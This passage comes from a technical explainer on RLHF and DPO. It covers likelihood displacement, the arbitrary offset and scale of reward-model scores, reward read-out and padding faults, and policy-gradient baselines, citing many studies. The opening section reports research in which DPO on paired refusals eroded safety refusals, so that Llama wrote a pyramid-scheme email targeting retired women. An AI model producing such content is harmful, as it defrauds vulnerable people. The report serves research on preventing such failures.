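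Gemma and Llama already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs the preferred and rejected texts were both refusals. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training queries fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out queries. In one example, Llama had written two nearly identical refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

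Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two harmful answers, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset. The team used the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, which was 50 times the rate in their other experiments, so a lower rate might have done less harm. The result is still a serious concern for small pipelines, because sampling two answers from a model that already behaves fairly well is an easy and common way to make pairs.

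### The disagreement over the cause

Several groups had noticed displacement before Razin and colleagues named it, and they proposed different causes. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues saw DPO lose accuracy on pairs with a small edit distance, where few changes turn one text into the other. Razin and colleagues accept that Pal's group showed this in controlled settings, but found that it did not carry over to ordinary data. When they ranked UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, preferred texts gained probability at almost every point in the ranking, and the few falls were small. The similarity of the two texts' final hidden states predicted displacement no better than edit distance did.

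These findings are compatible. Two identical texts have a CHES score of 0, so near-copies will tend to score near zero, below pairs whose rejected text is much longer. A pair that differs by a single word is more like the one-token experiments, where the result depends on the vectors for the two words. Edit distance can therefore matter in a dataset of one-word edits even if it predicts nothing in UltraFeedback. Razin's negative result does not show that rejected texts made by swapping words are safe to train on.

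In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) also attributed displacement to similarity between the paired texts, along with limited model capacity and larger datasets. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, both texts became less likely. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from models of differing ability, the preferred texts became more likely. The comparison changes both the model and the dataset, so it can't separate the effects of capacity and similarity. Razin's one-token experiments show that neither a small model nor a large dataset is necessary for displacement, though either may make it worse.

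Dataset size matters because training on one pair also affects similar texts in other pairs. Kim and colleagues analyse a DPO step without this effect. In their analysis, a text becomes more likely whenever it wins more often in the data than the policy's own probabilities imply, so a text that always wins should never become less likely. One step on a single pair matched this prediction, except that a text similar to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. But after one step on a whole set of pairs, many preferred texts had become less likely. The researchers attribute this to similarities in meaning between the answers, which is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the similarity.

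For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues derive how much training on one query's preference pair affects a second query's preferred token. The effect is proportional to the similarity of the two queries' hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient. If the two pairs share no tokens, the coefficient is the probability, given the second query, of the first pair's rejected token minus that of its preferred token. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, the coefficient is −0.2, so training on the first pair makes the second query's preferred token less likely. The effect is stronger if one query's preferred token is the other's rejected token. Something similar may have happened with the refusals, since most pairs had a refusal as the rejected answer and refusals tend to use the same phrases.

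Two other explanations have less support. Rafailov and colleagues suggested that the supervised fine-tuning before DPO was responsible, but Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models trained without it. Ren and Sutherland suggested that pushing down an unlikely text shifts probability towards answers that are already likely. They analysed a model whose hidden states stay fixed during training, but Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token never loses probability in that setting.

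### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to drop the pairs that cause the problem. Computing CHES scores takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. They compared the result with two alternatives: adding a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred text, and replacing the pairs with human-labelled ones that always pair a refusal with a harmful answer. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred texts.

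| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the likelihood term |

Filtering gave better refusal rates than the likelihood term but left only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when Razin and colleagues kept more than that. A team that starts with a few thousand pairs might have too little data left after filtering, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering helps with ordinary instruction-following. Making distinct pairs from the start would waste less data.

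Adding the likelihood term doesn't require filtering the pairs. Its contribution to the preferred text's log-probability is never negative, because it pushes the model's weights along g⁺. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive, developed for pairs with small edit distances, likewise adds a term that keeps the preferred text's likelihood high. However, the likelihood term's coefficient has to be tuned. Razin's team tried three values for each model and needed one ten times as large for Gemma as for Llama.

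Yang and colleagues' method, DPO-Shift, multiplies the rejected text's term in the loss by a number f between 0 and 1. Equal falls in both log-probabilities then raise the loss instead of cancelling. The two terms for a shared opening no longer fully cancel either, so training pushes the opening's probability up with a weight of 1 − f. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), the preferred text's log-probability stops falling once f is below two-thirds. At f = 0.95 it still falls, by 0.425 units instead of 0.5.

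A small f weakens the distinction between the two texts. Yang and colleagues prove that, after one step, the changes in the preferred text's probability and in how well the policy separates the texts both scale with 1 − f. On UltraFeedback, the probability rose on average and the separation fell, so they recommend values of f near 1. With f = 0.95, perplexity on the preferred test texts was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for plain DPO. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token, so plain DPO gave a typical token about a quarter of the probability that the model trained with f = 0.95 gave it.

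The evidence that DPO-Shift improves answers is weaker. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers out of 10, plain DPO scored 6.51 with Llama 3-8B and 6.88 with Qwen 2-7B. Yang and colleagues tried 16 versions of DPO-Shift, of which 7 beat plain DPO with Llama and 3 with Qwen. The best versions scored 6.74 with Llama and 7.04 with Qwen, but picking the best of 16 runs favours DPO-Shift. With f = 0.5, both models did clearly worse than with plain DPO. Values of f above 1 are dangerous because the loss then goes down when both texts become less likely. At f = 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

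Researchers keep proposing new losses, which suggests that none of these remedies has solved the problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both texts to zero, and replaces the KL divergence underlying DPO with other measures of distance. *ACPO* (2026) puts asymmetric constraints on preference training for models that read images. *LeanPO* (2025) argues that repetition in video data makes displacement worse in video models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue. It suggests using ambiguous pairs only as comparisons that help locate a better policy, instead of training on them directly with a loss like DPO's.

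### When displacement is harmless

A drop in the preferred answer's probability does no harm if that probability moves to equally good answers. A request for a goldfish poem has many good answers, so a policy that becomes less likely to write one particular poem may still write others that are just as good. When a maths problem has only a few correct answers, almost any displacement is harmful. Razin and colleagues suggest that this may explain why several groups saw DPO reduce scores on maths and reasoning tests.

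On AlpacaFarm, Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO made both the preferred and the rejected texts less likely, while supervised training on the preferred texts alone made both more likely. The drop looks harmless in this case, because DPO's answers still scored higher with the reward model the team used to measure quality.

Telling harmful displacement from harmless displacement requires generating answers from the trained policy and checking them, because the log-probability of the preferred texts falls in both cases. In the refusal experiment, it fell for Gemma by 59 in the run that made refusals rarer and by 46 in the filtered run that made them more common.

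## Why a reward model's score has no fixed zero or unit

A reward model's score of 2.0 means very little on its own. The Bradley-Terry loss does not fix a zero point, so the zero can differ for every query, and the size of a score gap depends on how consistent the labellers were and on the details of training. This matters for REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO because they start from the score for a single answer, whereas DPO trains only on differences between two answers.

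### The zero point

Add any number C(x) to every score for query x, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For each pair,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [ r(x, y⁺) + C(x) ] − [ r(x, y⁻) + C(x) ]

= r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so it is the same for r′ as for r. The query offset, C(x), could be +10 for the goldfish poem and −4 for a pie recipe. It can't be determined from any amount of preference data, because every pair compares two answers to the same query. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves that with enough comparisons the estimated reward converges to the true one, but only up to an additive constant.

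Gradient descent therefore does not push the scores toward any particular offset. If the backbone is frozen, the head's weights on features that never differ within a pair, such as the topic, stay at their random initial values. A query's topic therefore adds an arbitrary amount to the score of every response to that query. Training the backbone makes the offset harder to predict but does not fix its value.

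In the small-model runs by Haque and colleagues, reward models trained with the same loss gave very different mean scores before reinforcement learning. The three built on a 160-million-parameter model, one for each text collection, gave means between −8.5 and −8.4. The three built on a 70-million-parameter model gave means between 5.8 and 6.6, although the larger model was more fluent. These results suggest that the starting weights mattered more than the data, though the means varied more for a 410-million-parameter model, from −4.3 to 1.2. The team rightly compares raw scores only within a run.

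Changing only the random seed can move a reward model's zero. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports results for 2.8-billion-parameter reward models trained with four seeds on the same data. The models ranked summaries about equally well, with almost identical accuracies of about 67%. But their mean scores on the validation summaries, presumably taken before the team reset the zero, had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, which is larger than the standard deviation of 1.4 for individual scores within a single run.

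The lack of a fixed zero is a practical problem for anyone who combines reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined several, hoping that their errors would differ. Suppose one model scores two answers 5 and 4, and another scores them −3 and −1. Taking the lower score for each answer always gives the second model's ranking, only because its zero is lower. To prevent this, they added a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss. That term is smallest when the two scores are equal and opposite, so a gap of 3 becomes scores of 1.5 and −1.5. The fix takes little enough compute for a small pipeline, but it puts the zero midway between the scores of the two answers in each training pair, which may be far from the average score of what the policy writes.

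### What sets the size of a score gap

The scale of the scores is less arbitrary than the zero, because doubling every score changes the loss. Lambert presents the Bradley-Terry model by giving each text a positive strength, exp(r), where r is its score. A text's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Adding a constant to both scores multiplies both strengths by the same factor, so the chances don't change. A gap of 1 always means that one strength is about 2.7 times the other, so the gap is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers one text.

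The unit of a reward model's score reflects agreement between labellers, not quality. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and the labellers chose independently, each would have to pick the better text about 84% of the time to reach that rate, and the reward gap that best fits their choices would be 1.6. If labellers agreed 95% of the time on the same texts, the best-fitting gap would be 3.6. More careful labelling therefore produces larger reward gaps even when the answers are no better.

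Reward models reach these gaps only if training stops at the right point. When the model can separate a pair perfectly, there is no best gap, so the gap keeps growing, though ever more slowly. If each step widens the gap in proportion to the model's remaining error, reaching a gap of 6 takes about 18 times as many steps as reaching 3. Repeated passes over a small dataset make the problem worse because the model can memorise noisy labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used a single pass to avoid overfitting to its small amount of human data.

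Regularization, meaning any term or rule that discourages extreme fits, limits the score gap directly. Weight decay does this by shrinking the weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to the reward model's own loss. As the predicted preference probability p approaches 1, the push against a wider gap grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p), so it is ten times as strong at 0.999 as at 0.99 and the best gap stays finite. The paper presents this as a guarantee against over-optimization of the reward model. The term does keep the gap bounded, but the model can still give the wrong text the higher score.

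In practice, score gaps only roughly match the log odds they are supposed to represent. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* plots accuracy against predicted gap and shows that accuracy rises with the gap but does not follow the logistic curve that the loss assumes. The paper tentatively attributes the mismatch to its unusually varied validation set. Large gaps are also inherently hard to estimate. The error bound in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one response beats the other. This factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 100 when p is 0.99.

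### How offset and scale affect the best policy

Whether any of this matters depends on what the policy does with the scores. For a single query, the objective J from the first section can be rearranged as

J = β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* )

where

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by exp(r/β), then rescales.

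Adding an offset C(x) to the reward doesn't change the best policy, because it multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that all rewards differing only by a function of the query lead to the same best policy. It also shows that DPO's implied reward, β log( π / π_ref ), is the member of each such family for which Z(x) = 1. DPO's reward therefore does have a fixed zero, which it gives to any answer that is exactly as probable under the trained policy as under the reference model.

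A change of scale does not drop out. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gives

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [ π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] × exp( ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / β )

When the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers whose scores differ by 1, the optimal policy with β = 1 favors the higher-scoring answer by 2.7 to 1. Tripling every score raises those odds to 20 to 1, and so does dividing β by 3, because c·r/β equals r/(β/c). For the whole objective, J with scores c·r and coefficient β is c times J with scores r and coefficient β/c. The extra factor of c also scales the gradients, but Adam largely cancels this.

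At β = 0.05, a common setting, a gap of 1 gives odds of about 485 million to 1. Real runs stop well short of this. In an experiment where the true reward function was known, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many texts from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million samples, their policies were still clearly below that optimum, though longer training closed most of the difference. Small pipelines usually train on far fewer samples, so π* describes the direction of their training better than the policy they end up with.

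Differences in reward scale make β hard to compare between papers, and they can also arise within one paper. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* used β = 0.05 at every model size, but the scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 at 2.8 billion parameters and 1.9 at 6.9 billion. Relative to that spread, the KL penalty was about 30% weaker for the larger model. This comparison is rough because the spread includes both gaps between answers to the same query, which affect the best policy, and offsets between queries, which don't.

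Setting a target for the KL divergence is one way to deal with the reward's lack of a fixed unit. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they raised β whenever the policy was further away than intended and lowered it when the policy was closer. Their rule changed β by at most 2% at a time, so compensating for a tripling of the reward scale would take at least 56 adjustments, a large share of a run with only a few hundred updates.

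### Where the pipeline reads the score

A transformer reward model produces a number at every token. Each number depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole answer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* uses the score at the end-of-text token, which marks where an answer stops, and discards the rest. In one summary ending "leave me alone?", the output was −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token. In every model the team examined, outputs before the end token were almost always negative.

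A reward model's outputs before the end of an answer are poor estimates of quality because the loss never used them. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained standard reward models on seven base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their scores at the end of each answer identified the better answer in 84% to 94% of pairs, but their scores halfway through did so in only 48% to 60%, close to guessing. The intermediate scores were also at the wrong level, typically about 4.5 points from the final score with a 4-billion-parameter model.

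The missing information in a half-finished answer explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Nikulkov added two terms to the loss, one pulling every intermediate output towards the final score and one pulling neighbouring outputs together. At 14 billion parameters, accuracy halfway through an answer rose from 60% to 89% without falling on complete answers. The smallest models gained less. At 0.6 billion parameters, halfway accuracy rose from 48% to 64%, so a small reward model trained this way would still be unreliable on incomplete answers.

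### Cut-off answers and confused padding

Incomplete answers are common in training because every pipeline sets a maximum length. If the policy reaches that length before producing an end token, the last available score comes from a position that the reward model's loss never trained. The resulting error affects only the cut-off answers to a query, so it does not cancel as a query offset would, and the policy learns from it.

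The usual remedy is to give every unfinished answer a fixed score. Ziegler and colleagues gave −1 to any story continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, and to any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* likewise gives −1 to summaries with no end token. The paper describes this as a way to make the reward well defined and discourage overlong answers.

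A score of −1 for an unfinished response is a penalty only if finished responses usually score higher. Ziegler's team had scaled its rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so −1 was clearly below average. In one of the small-model runs, raw scores averaged −8.5, so an unfinished response given −1 would score 7.5 points above average. Even after the average is reset to 0, −1 may not be a penalty for every query. For one Reddit post in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave the human-written summary −1.7 and the supervised model's summary −3.4, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher than both. The trained policies in that study still learned to finish, probably because good finished summaries could score much higher, as the policy's own summary of the post did at 2.9.

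Padding causes a related fault. To process answers of different lengths together, software fills up the shorter ones with a padding token, and many pipelines reuse the end token for this. Supervised fine-tuning excludes padding from the loss, so in these pipelines it also excludes the real end token. The model therefore never learns to stop, and many of its answers run into the length limit.

Using the same token for padding and for the end of the text can also change where the pipeline reads the score. Pipelines commonly find the first padding token and read the score one position before it. That position holds the end token if padding has its own token, but if the token is shared, the first match is the end token itself, and the score is read at the last word or punctuation mark. In the summary above, the score would be 0.24 instead of 0.65, or −1.83 if the policy had left out the question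 mark. This does little harm if the reward model learned from scores read at the same position. It is dangerous when a team downloads a reward model and reads it with different code, because the final punctuation can then shift the reward by a point or two. If the fault occurs only with some answer formats, the pipeline ends up rewarding the format.

Padding is otherwise fairly safe. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* compared left padding with right padding, using attention masks to hide the padding from the model, and the average score differed by less than 0.001.

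### How the early papers fixed the zero

An offset in the reward does not change the best policy, but *Direct Preference Optimization* and Tajwar et al. both note that it can make policy gradients noisier and training unstable. The early OpenAI papers all dealt with the offset before reinforcement learning began.

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four texts. Their loss compared exp(r) for the chosen text with the sum of exp(r) over all four, so adding the same constant to all four rewards also left the loss unchanged. They fixed the zero and the unit by rescaling the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on texts written by the reference model. They said they did this to keep the scale consistent across training. In some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new random head. Without rescaling, the policy's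 rewards could have jumped at every replacement.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the trained reward model's outputs so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. This fixed the zero but left the unit as whatever the Bradley-Terry loss had produced. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* did the same, setting the average score of the contractors' answers to 0.

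*Direct Preference Optimization* describes human baselines as a one-sample estimate of the normalizing term β log Z(x), which differs from query to query. This description fits pipelines that subtract the score of a human answer to the same query. Stiennon's team and the InstructGPT team instead describe a single average over a whole dataset, which shifts all scores equally and so leaves the differences between queries in place. A constant chosen before training also becomes outdated as the policy's answers improve and its average score rises above zero.

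## Training on raw scores without a baseline

The early OpenAI teams shifted the reward model's scores to set a new zero point before reinforcement learning began. If a pipeline skips this step and also subtracts no baseline during training, it multiplies each update by the raw score. The policy still improves on average, but an arbitrary offset of a few points can add enough noise to the updates to hide the improvement.

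### The REINFORCE gradient

Leaving the KL penalty aside, the expected score for one query x is

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and θ stands for the policy's weights. An answer's score does not depend on the policy's weights, so only the probabilities change with θ:

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

Nobody can compute a sum over every possible text. The chain rule for the logarithm offers a way round, because it gives ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this into the sum gives

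∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

The last expression is an average over the policy's own answers, so a pipeline can estimate it by sampling a few answers. REINFORCE uses this estimate as the direction of each step.

Now subtract a baseline b from every score. The change in the expected gradient is −E[ b ∇log π(y | x) ], and

E[ b ∇log π(y | x) ] = b Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

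The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline b may differ from query to query, but it must not depend on the sampled answer, because then it could not move outside the sum. REINFORCE has included a baseline from the start. Lambert notes that the O and R in its name stand for "offset reinforcement", meaning the reward minus a baseline.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy can give only two answers to a query, A with a score of 6.0 and B with a score of 6.5. A single logit θ sets the probability of B to σ(θ). At θ = 0, each answer has probability 0.5, and the gradient of log π with respect to θ is 0.5 for B and −0.5 for A. The update makes B more likely when the product of score and gradient is positive.

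| Scores used in the update | Gradient if A is sampled | Gradient if B is sampled | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 6.0 and 6.5 | −3.0 | +3.25 | 0.125 | 3.125 |
| Minus a baseline of 6.25: −0.25 and 0.25 | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Raw, shifted down by 12.5: −6.5 and −6.0 | +3.25 | −3.0 | 0.125 | 3.125 |

All three versions have the same mean gradient, as the proof shows. With raw scores, each sample raises the probability of whichever answer the policy sampled, so the useful signal is the small difference between two large, opposing gradients. The standard error of an average over n samples is 3.125/√n, which falls to 0.125 only at n = 625. With a baseline of 6.25, one sample of either answer gives the mean gradient exactly.

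Shifting both scores down by 12.5 leaves B ahead by the same half point, so the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change. But training on a sample of B now makes the policy less likely to produce B, and training on a sample of A makes it more likely to produce B.

For two equally likely answers, the number of samples needed for the standard error to equal the signal is

n = ( 2(m − b) / g )²

where m is the average score, b is the baseline and g is the gap between the scores. With the average of −8.5 that Haque and colleagues recorded for some of their small reward models, and a gap of 0.5, n is 1,156. A baseline that misses the average by a whole point still brings n down to 16, so even a crude baseline helps a great deal if it is roughly right for the query.

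At ordinary batch sizes, training on raw scores often moves the policy the wrong way. In the example, B becomes less likely about 40% of the time with a batch of 16 answers, about 35% with 64, and about 25% with 256.

Real policies share weights between queries, so some of the noise averages out across a batch, and 625 answers per query is only a rough indication of scale. A run with 420 updates on 256 answers each, about the size of the PPO run in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, generates 107,520 answers. That would cover 172 queries at 625 answers each.

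The Adam optimizer keeps large raw scores from causing large steps, but it does not solve the problem. In the example, the signal is only 4% of the typical gradient, so most of each step is random and the policy drifts towards B at about 4% of the speed it would reach with the right baseline.

### How the noise turns into lasting damage

Sampling errors do more than delay learning, because each one changes how often the policy samples A and B. Suppose the learning rate in the example is 1, which is large but makes the effect easy to see. If the first sample is A, θ falls to −3 and the probability of B drops from 50% to 4.7%. The mean gradient shrinks from 0.125 to 0.023. Each further sample of A lowers θ again, and there is a 56% chance that the next hundred samples are all A. With a baseline of 6.25, the same first sample would have raised θ to 0.125.

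Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that this effect is separate from noise. They studied bandits, problems in which a policy repeatedly picks one of a few options and receives a reward. Each policy has one baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient, and baselines the same distance above and below it have equal variance. They gave three options rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, started the policy with a strong preference for the two worse ones, and compared baselines half a point above and below the minimum-variance baseline.

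With the lower baseline, policies quickly settled on a single option, and some settled on the second best. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour committal. A low baseline leaves most rewards positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline ended at the best option.

In a simpler test, two options had rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, which has the same effect as training on raw scores of 2 and 1. The test used three step sizes, with 100 runs at each. The number of runs that got stuck on the worse option rose from 5 at the smallest step size to 14 at the middle one and 22 at the largest. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have guaranteed success, because every update would then have favoured the better option.

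These experiments used natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled option, so the policy can approach certainty very fast. Chung and colleagues prove that with the plain gradient, the two-option policy eventually finds the better option, but they also report that it can stay near the worse one for a long time when the baseline is negative. This eventual convergence has little practical value for a small pipeline that stops after a few hundred updates.

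*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with positive rewards and no baseline, natural policy gradient has a nonzero chance of settling on worse options forever. With the policy's true expected reward as the baseline, and a suitable learning rate, it reaches the best option with probability 1. The variance of the gradient is unbounded in both cases, so lower variance can't explain the difference. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, which stops the probability of the best option from vanishing before the policy has sampled it enough. The proof assumes an exact baseline and a separate parameter for each option, neither of which a language model has.

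Reusing a batch makes sampling errors worse. If a pipeline takes four steps on one batch, each step contains nearly the same error, so the total error is about four times that of a single step. If each step uses a fresh batch, the errors are independent and partly cancel, so the total is about twice that of a single step. PPO's clip limits how far one batch can move the policy, but the sign of the score still sets the direction. With positive raw scores, PPO raises the probability of every sampled token until it reaches the clip limit.

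Scores that are all negative discourage the policy from repeating itself. That may be safe in a bandit with three options, but a language model can write an enormous number of texts, and any probability that its sampled answers lose has to go to texts it did not sample.

Suppose the policy in the shifted example can also write gibberish, with a score of −12 and a probability of 1%, and that each text has its own logit. A and B then have probabilities of 49.5% each. After one step at a learning rate of 1 on a batch with one A and one B, the probability of gibberish rises to 1.09%, although gibberish has by far the lowest score. With a baseline of −6.25, the probability falls slightly. The raw update does lower the probability of gibberish in expectation, but only because of the samples that contain gibberish, which are one in a hundred on average. A real policy can produce many bad texts that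 are much rarer than that, and a short run may never sample most of them.

Even with a good baseline, small batches leave the choice between equally rewarded behaviours partly to chance. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, simulated REINFORCE with a baseline on three options, two of which shared the highest reward and started out equally likely. With small batches and large steps, runs ended with very different policies, each favouring whichever of the two it had happened to sample more at the start. Both options had the same advantage, but the update to an option also grows with how often the policy samples it.

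### Which baselines remove query offsets

If the reward model adds an offset C(x) to every score for a query x, a baseline's quality depends on how accurately it estimates that offset. The table lists the common baselines.

| Baseline | What the pipeline subtracts | Extra cost | Offset that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean or running average | Average score across all queries | Almost none | C(x) minus the average offset |
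| Learned value | A network's prediction for the query | Another model to train | C(x) minus the network's estimate of it |
| Leave-one-out | Average score of the other sampled answers to the query | Several answers per query | None |
| Greedy answer | Score of the answer formed by always taking the most probable token | One more answer per query | None |
| Reference answer | Average score of the reference model's answers to the query | Answers generated once, before training | None |

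Subtracting the batch mean can even increase the number of samples some queries need. Suppose half the batch answers the query above, with raw scores of 6.0 and 6.5, and half answers a second query, with raw scores of −4.0 and −3.5. Subtracting the batch mean of 1.25 leaves 4.75 and 5.25 for the first query, and −5.25 and −4.75 for the second. By the formula above, the first query now needs 400 samples instead of 625, but the second needs 400 instead of 225. The policy still becomes more likely to repeat any answer to the first query and less likely to repeat any answer to the second.

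Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, samples K answers to each query. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = r_i − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j ≠ i} r_j

Adding C(x) to every score changes r_i and the average of the other scores by the same amount, so it cancels exactly. Leaving out the answer's own score keeps the baseline independent of that answer, as the proof requires. In the two-answer example with K = 2, a pair with one A and one B gives a gradient of 0.25, and a pair of identical answers gives 0. The mean is still 0.125, and the spread is now also 0.125. Reducing the spread to the size of the mean therefore takes two samples, compared with 625 using raw scores.

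GRPO's group average includes the answer's own score. Lambert shows that this makes every advantage (K − 1)/K times as large as in RLOO, as long as GRPO does not also divide by the standard deviation. With K = 2, GRPO's updates are half the size, which a higher learning rate can offset.

A greedy answer also removes the offset exactly, and in the example it has the same spread as a leave-one-out pair. It requires one extra answer that isn't used to train the policy, whereas RLOO trains the policy on every answer it samples. Reference answers add less work during training because the pipeline can generate and score them beforehand. But as the policy improves, nearly all its answers may score higher than the reference model's. The advantages are then mostly positive, and the committal behaviour can return.

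The most direct comparison of a batch-wide baseline with a per-query one comes from image generation. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained the image model Stable Diffusion with DDPO, a method based on PPO that normalizes each new reward with the mean and variance of past rewards for the same query. Training was stable on 45 queries, such as a request for a painting of a particular animal. Without the per-query normalization, training became unstable even on this small set.

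DDPO failed altogether when trained on more than 100,000 queries. Each query came up only about five times in the run, too few to estimate its average reward, so DDPO used the batch mean instead. Its average reward on training queries dropped from 0.269 before training to 0.246, and some of its images were meaningless noise. Deng and colleagues suggest that the missing per-query normalization caused the failure, and their experiment on 45 queries supports this. That experiment removed the per-query mean and variance together, so it does not show how much each contributed. They were also testing DDPO as a rival to their own method, which trains on the difference between the rewards of two images for the same query and remained stable.

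A small language-model pipeline that makes one pass over its queries can't build up a history of scores for any of them, so it has to sample several answers to each query at once or get a baseline for that query another way.

### Comparisons on language models

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, revived REINFORCE for RLHF when most teams used PPO. They trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to summarise Reddit posts or to hold dialogues like those in hh-rlhf. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those in the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

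| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per query | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per query | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO with two answers per query beat the running average by 3.5 to 9.7 points. Removing query offsets may explain part of this, but RLOO also generated twice as many answers, so its updates would have been less noisy anyway.

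Ahmadian and colleagues also argue that high variance matters less in RLHF than in older uses of reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so destructive updates are rarer than in a policy that starts from random weights. In their PPO runs, the setting that reduced variance least and added no bias reached the highest reward. This is a good argument against accepting bias to reduce variance further, but it doesn't support training on raw scores, because every method in the table subtracts some baseline, and a baseline can reduce variance without adding bias.

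In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested REINFORCE without a baseline. They compared sixteen algorithms (seventeen by another count in the paper) in more than 3,500 training runs on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. Each algorithm had the same compute budget and was tuned over three values for each of three settings. Two judge models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then compared the best version of each algorithm with the supervised model. The table shows how often each algorithm's model won.

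| Algorithm | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |

The baseline raised the win rate in all four columns, by 2 to 6 points. The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because each win rate is based on 200 queries, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. The four columns are also not independent, since both judges assessed the same tasks.

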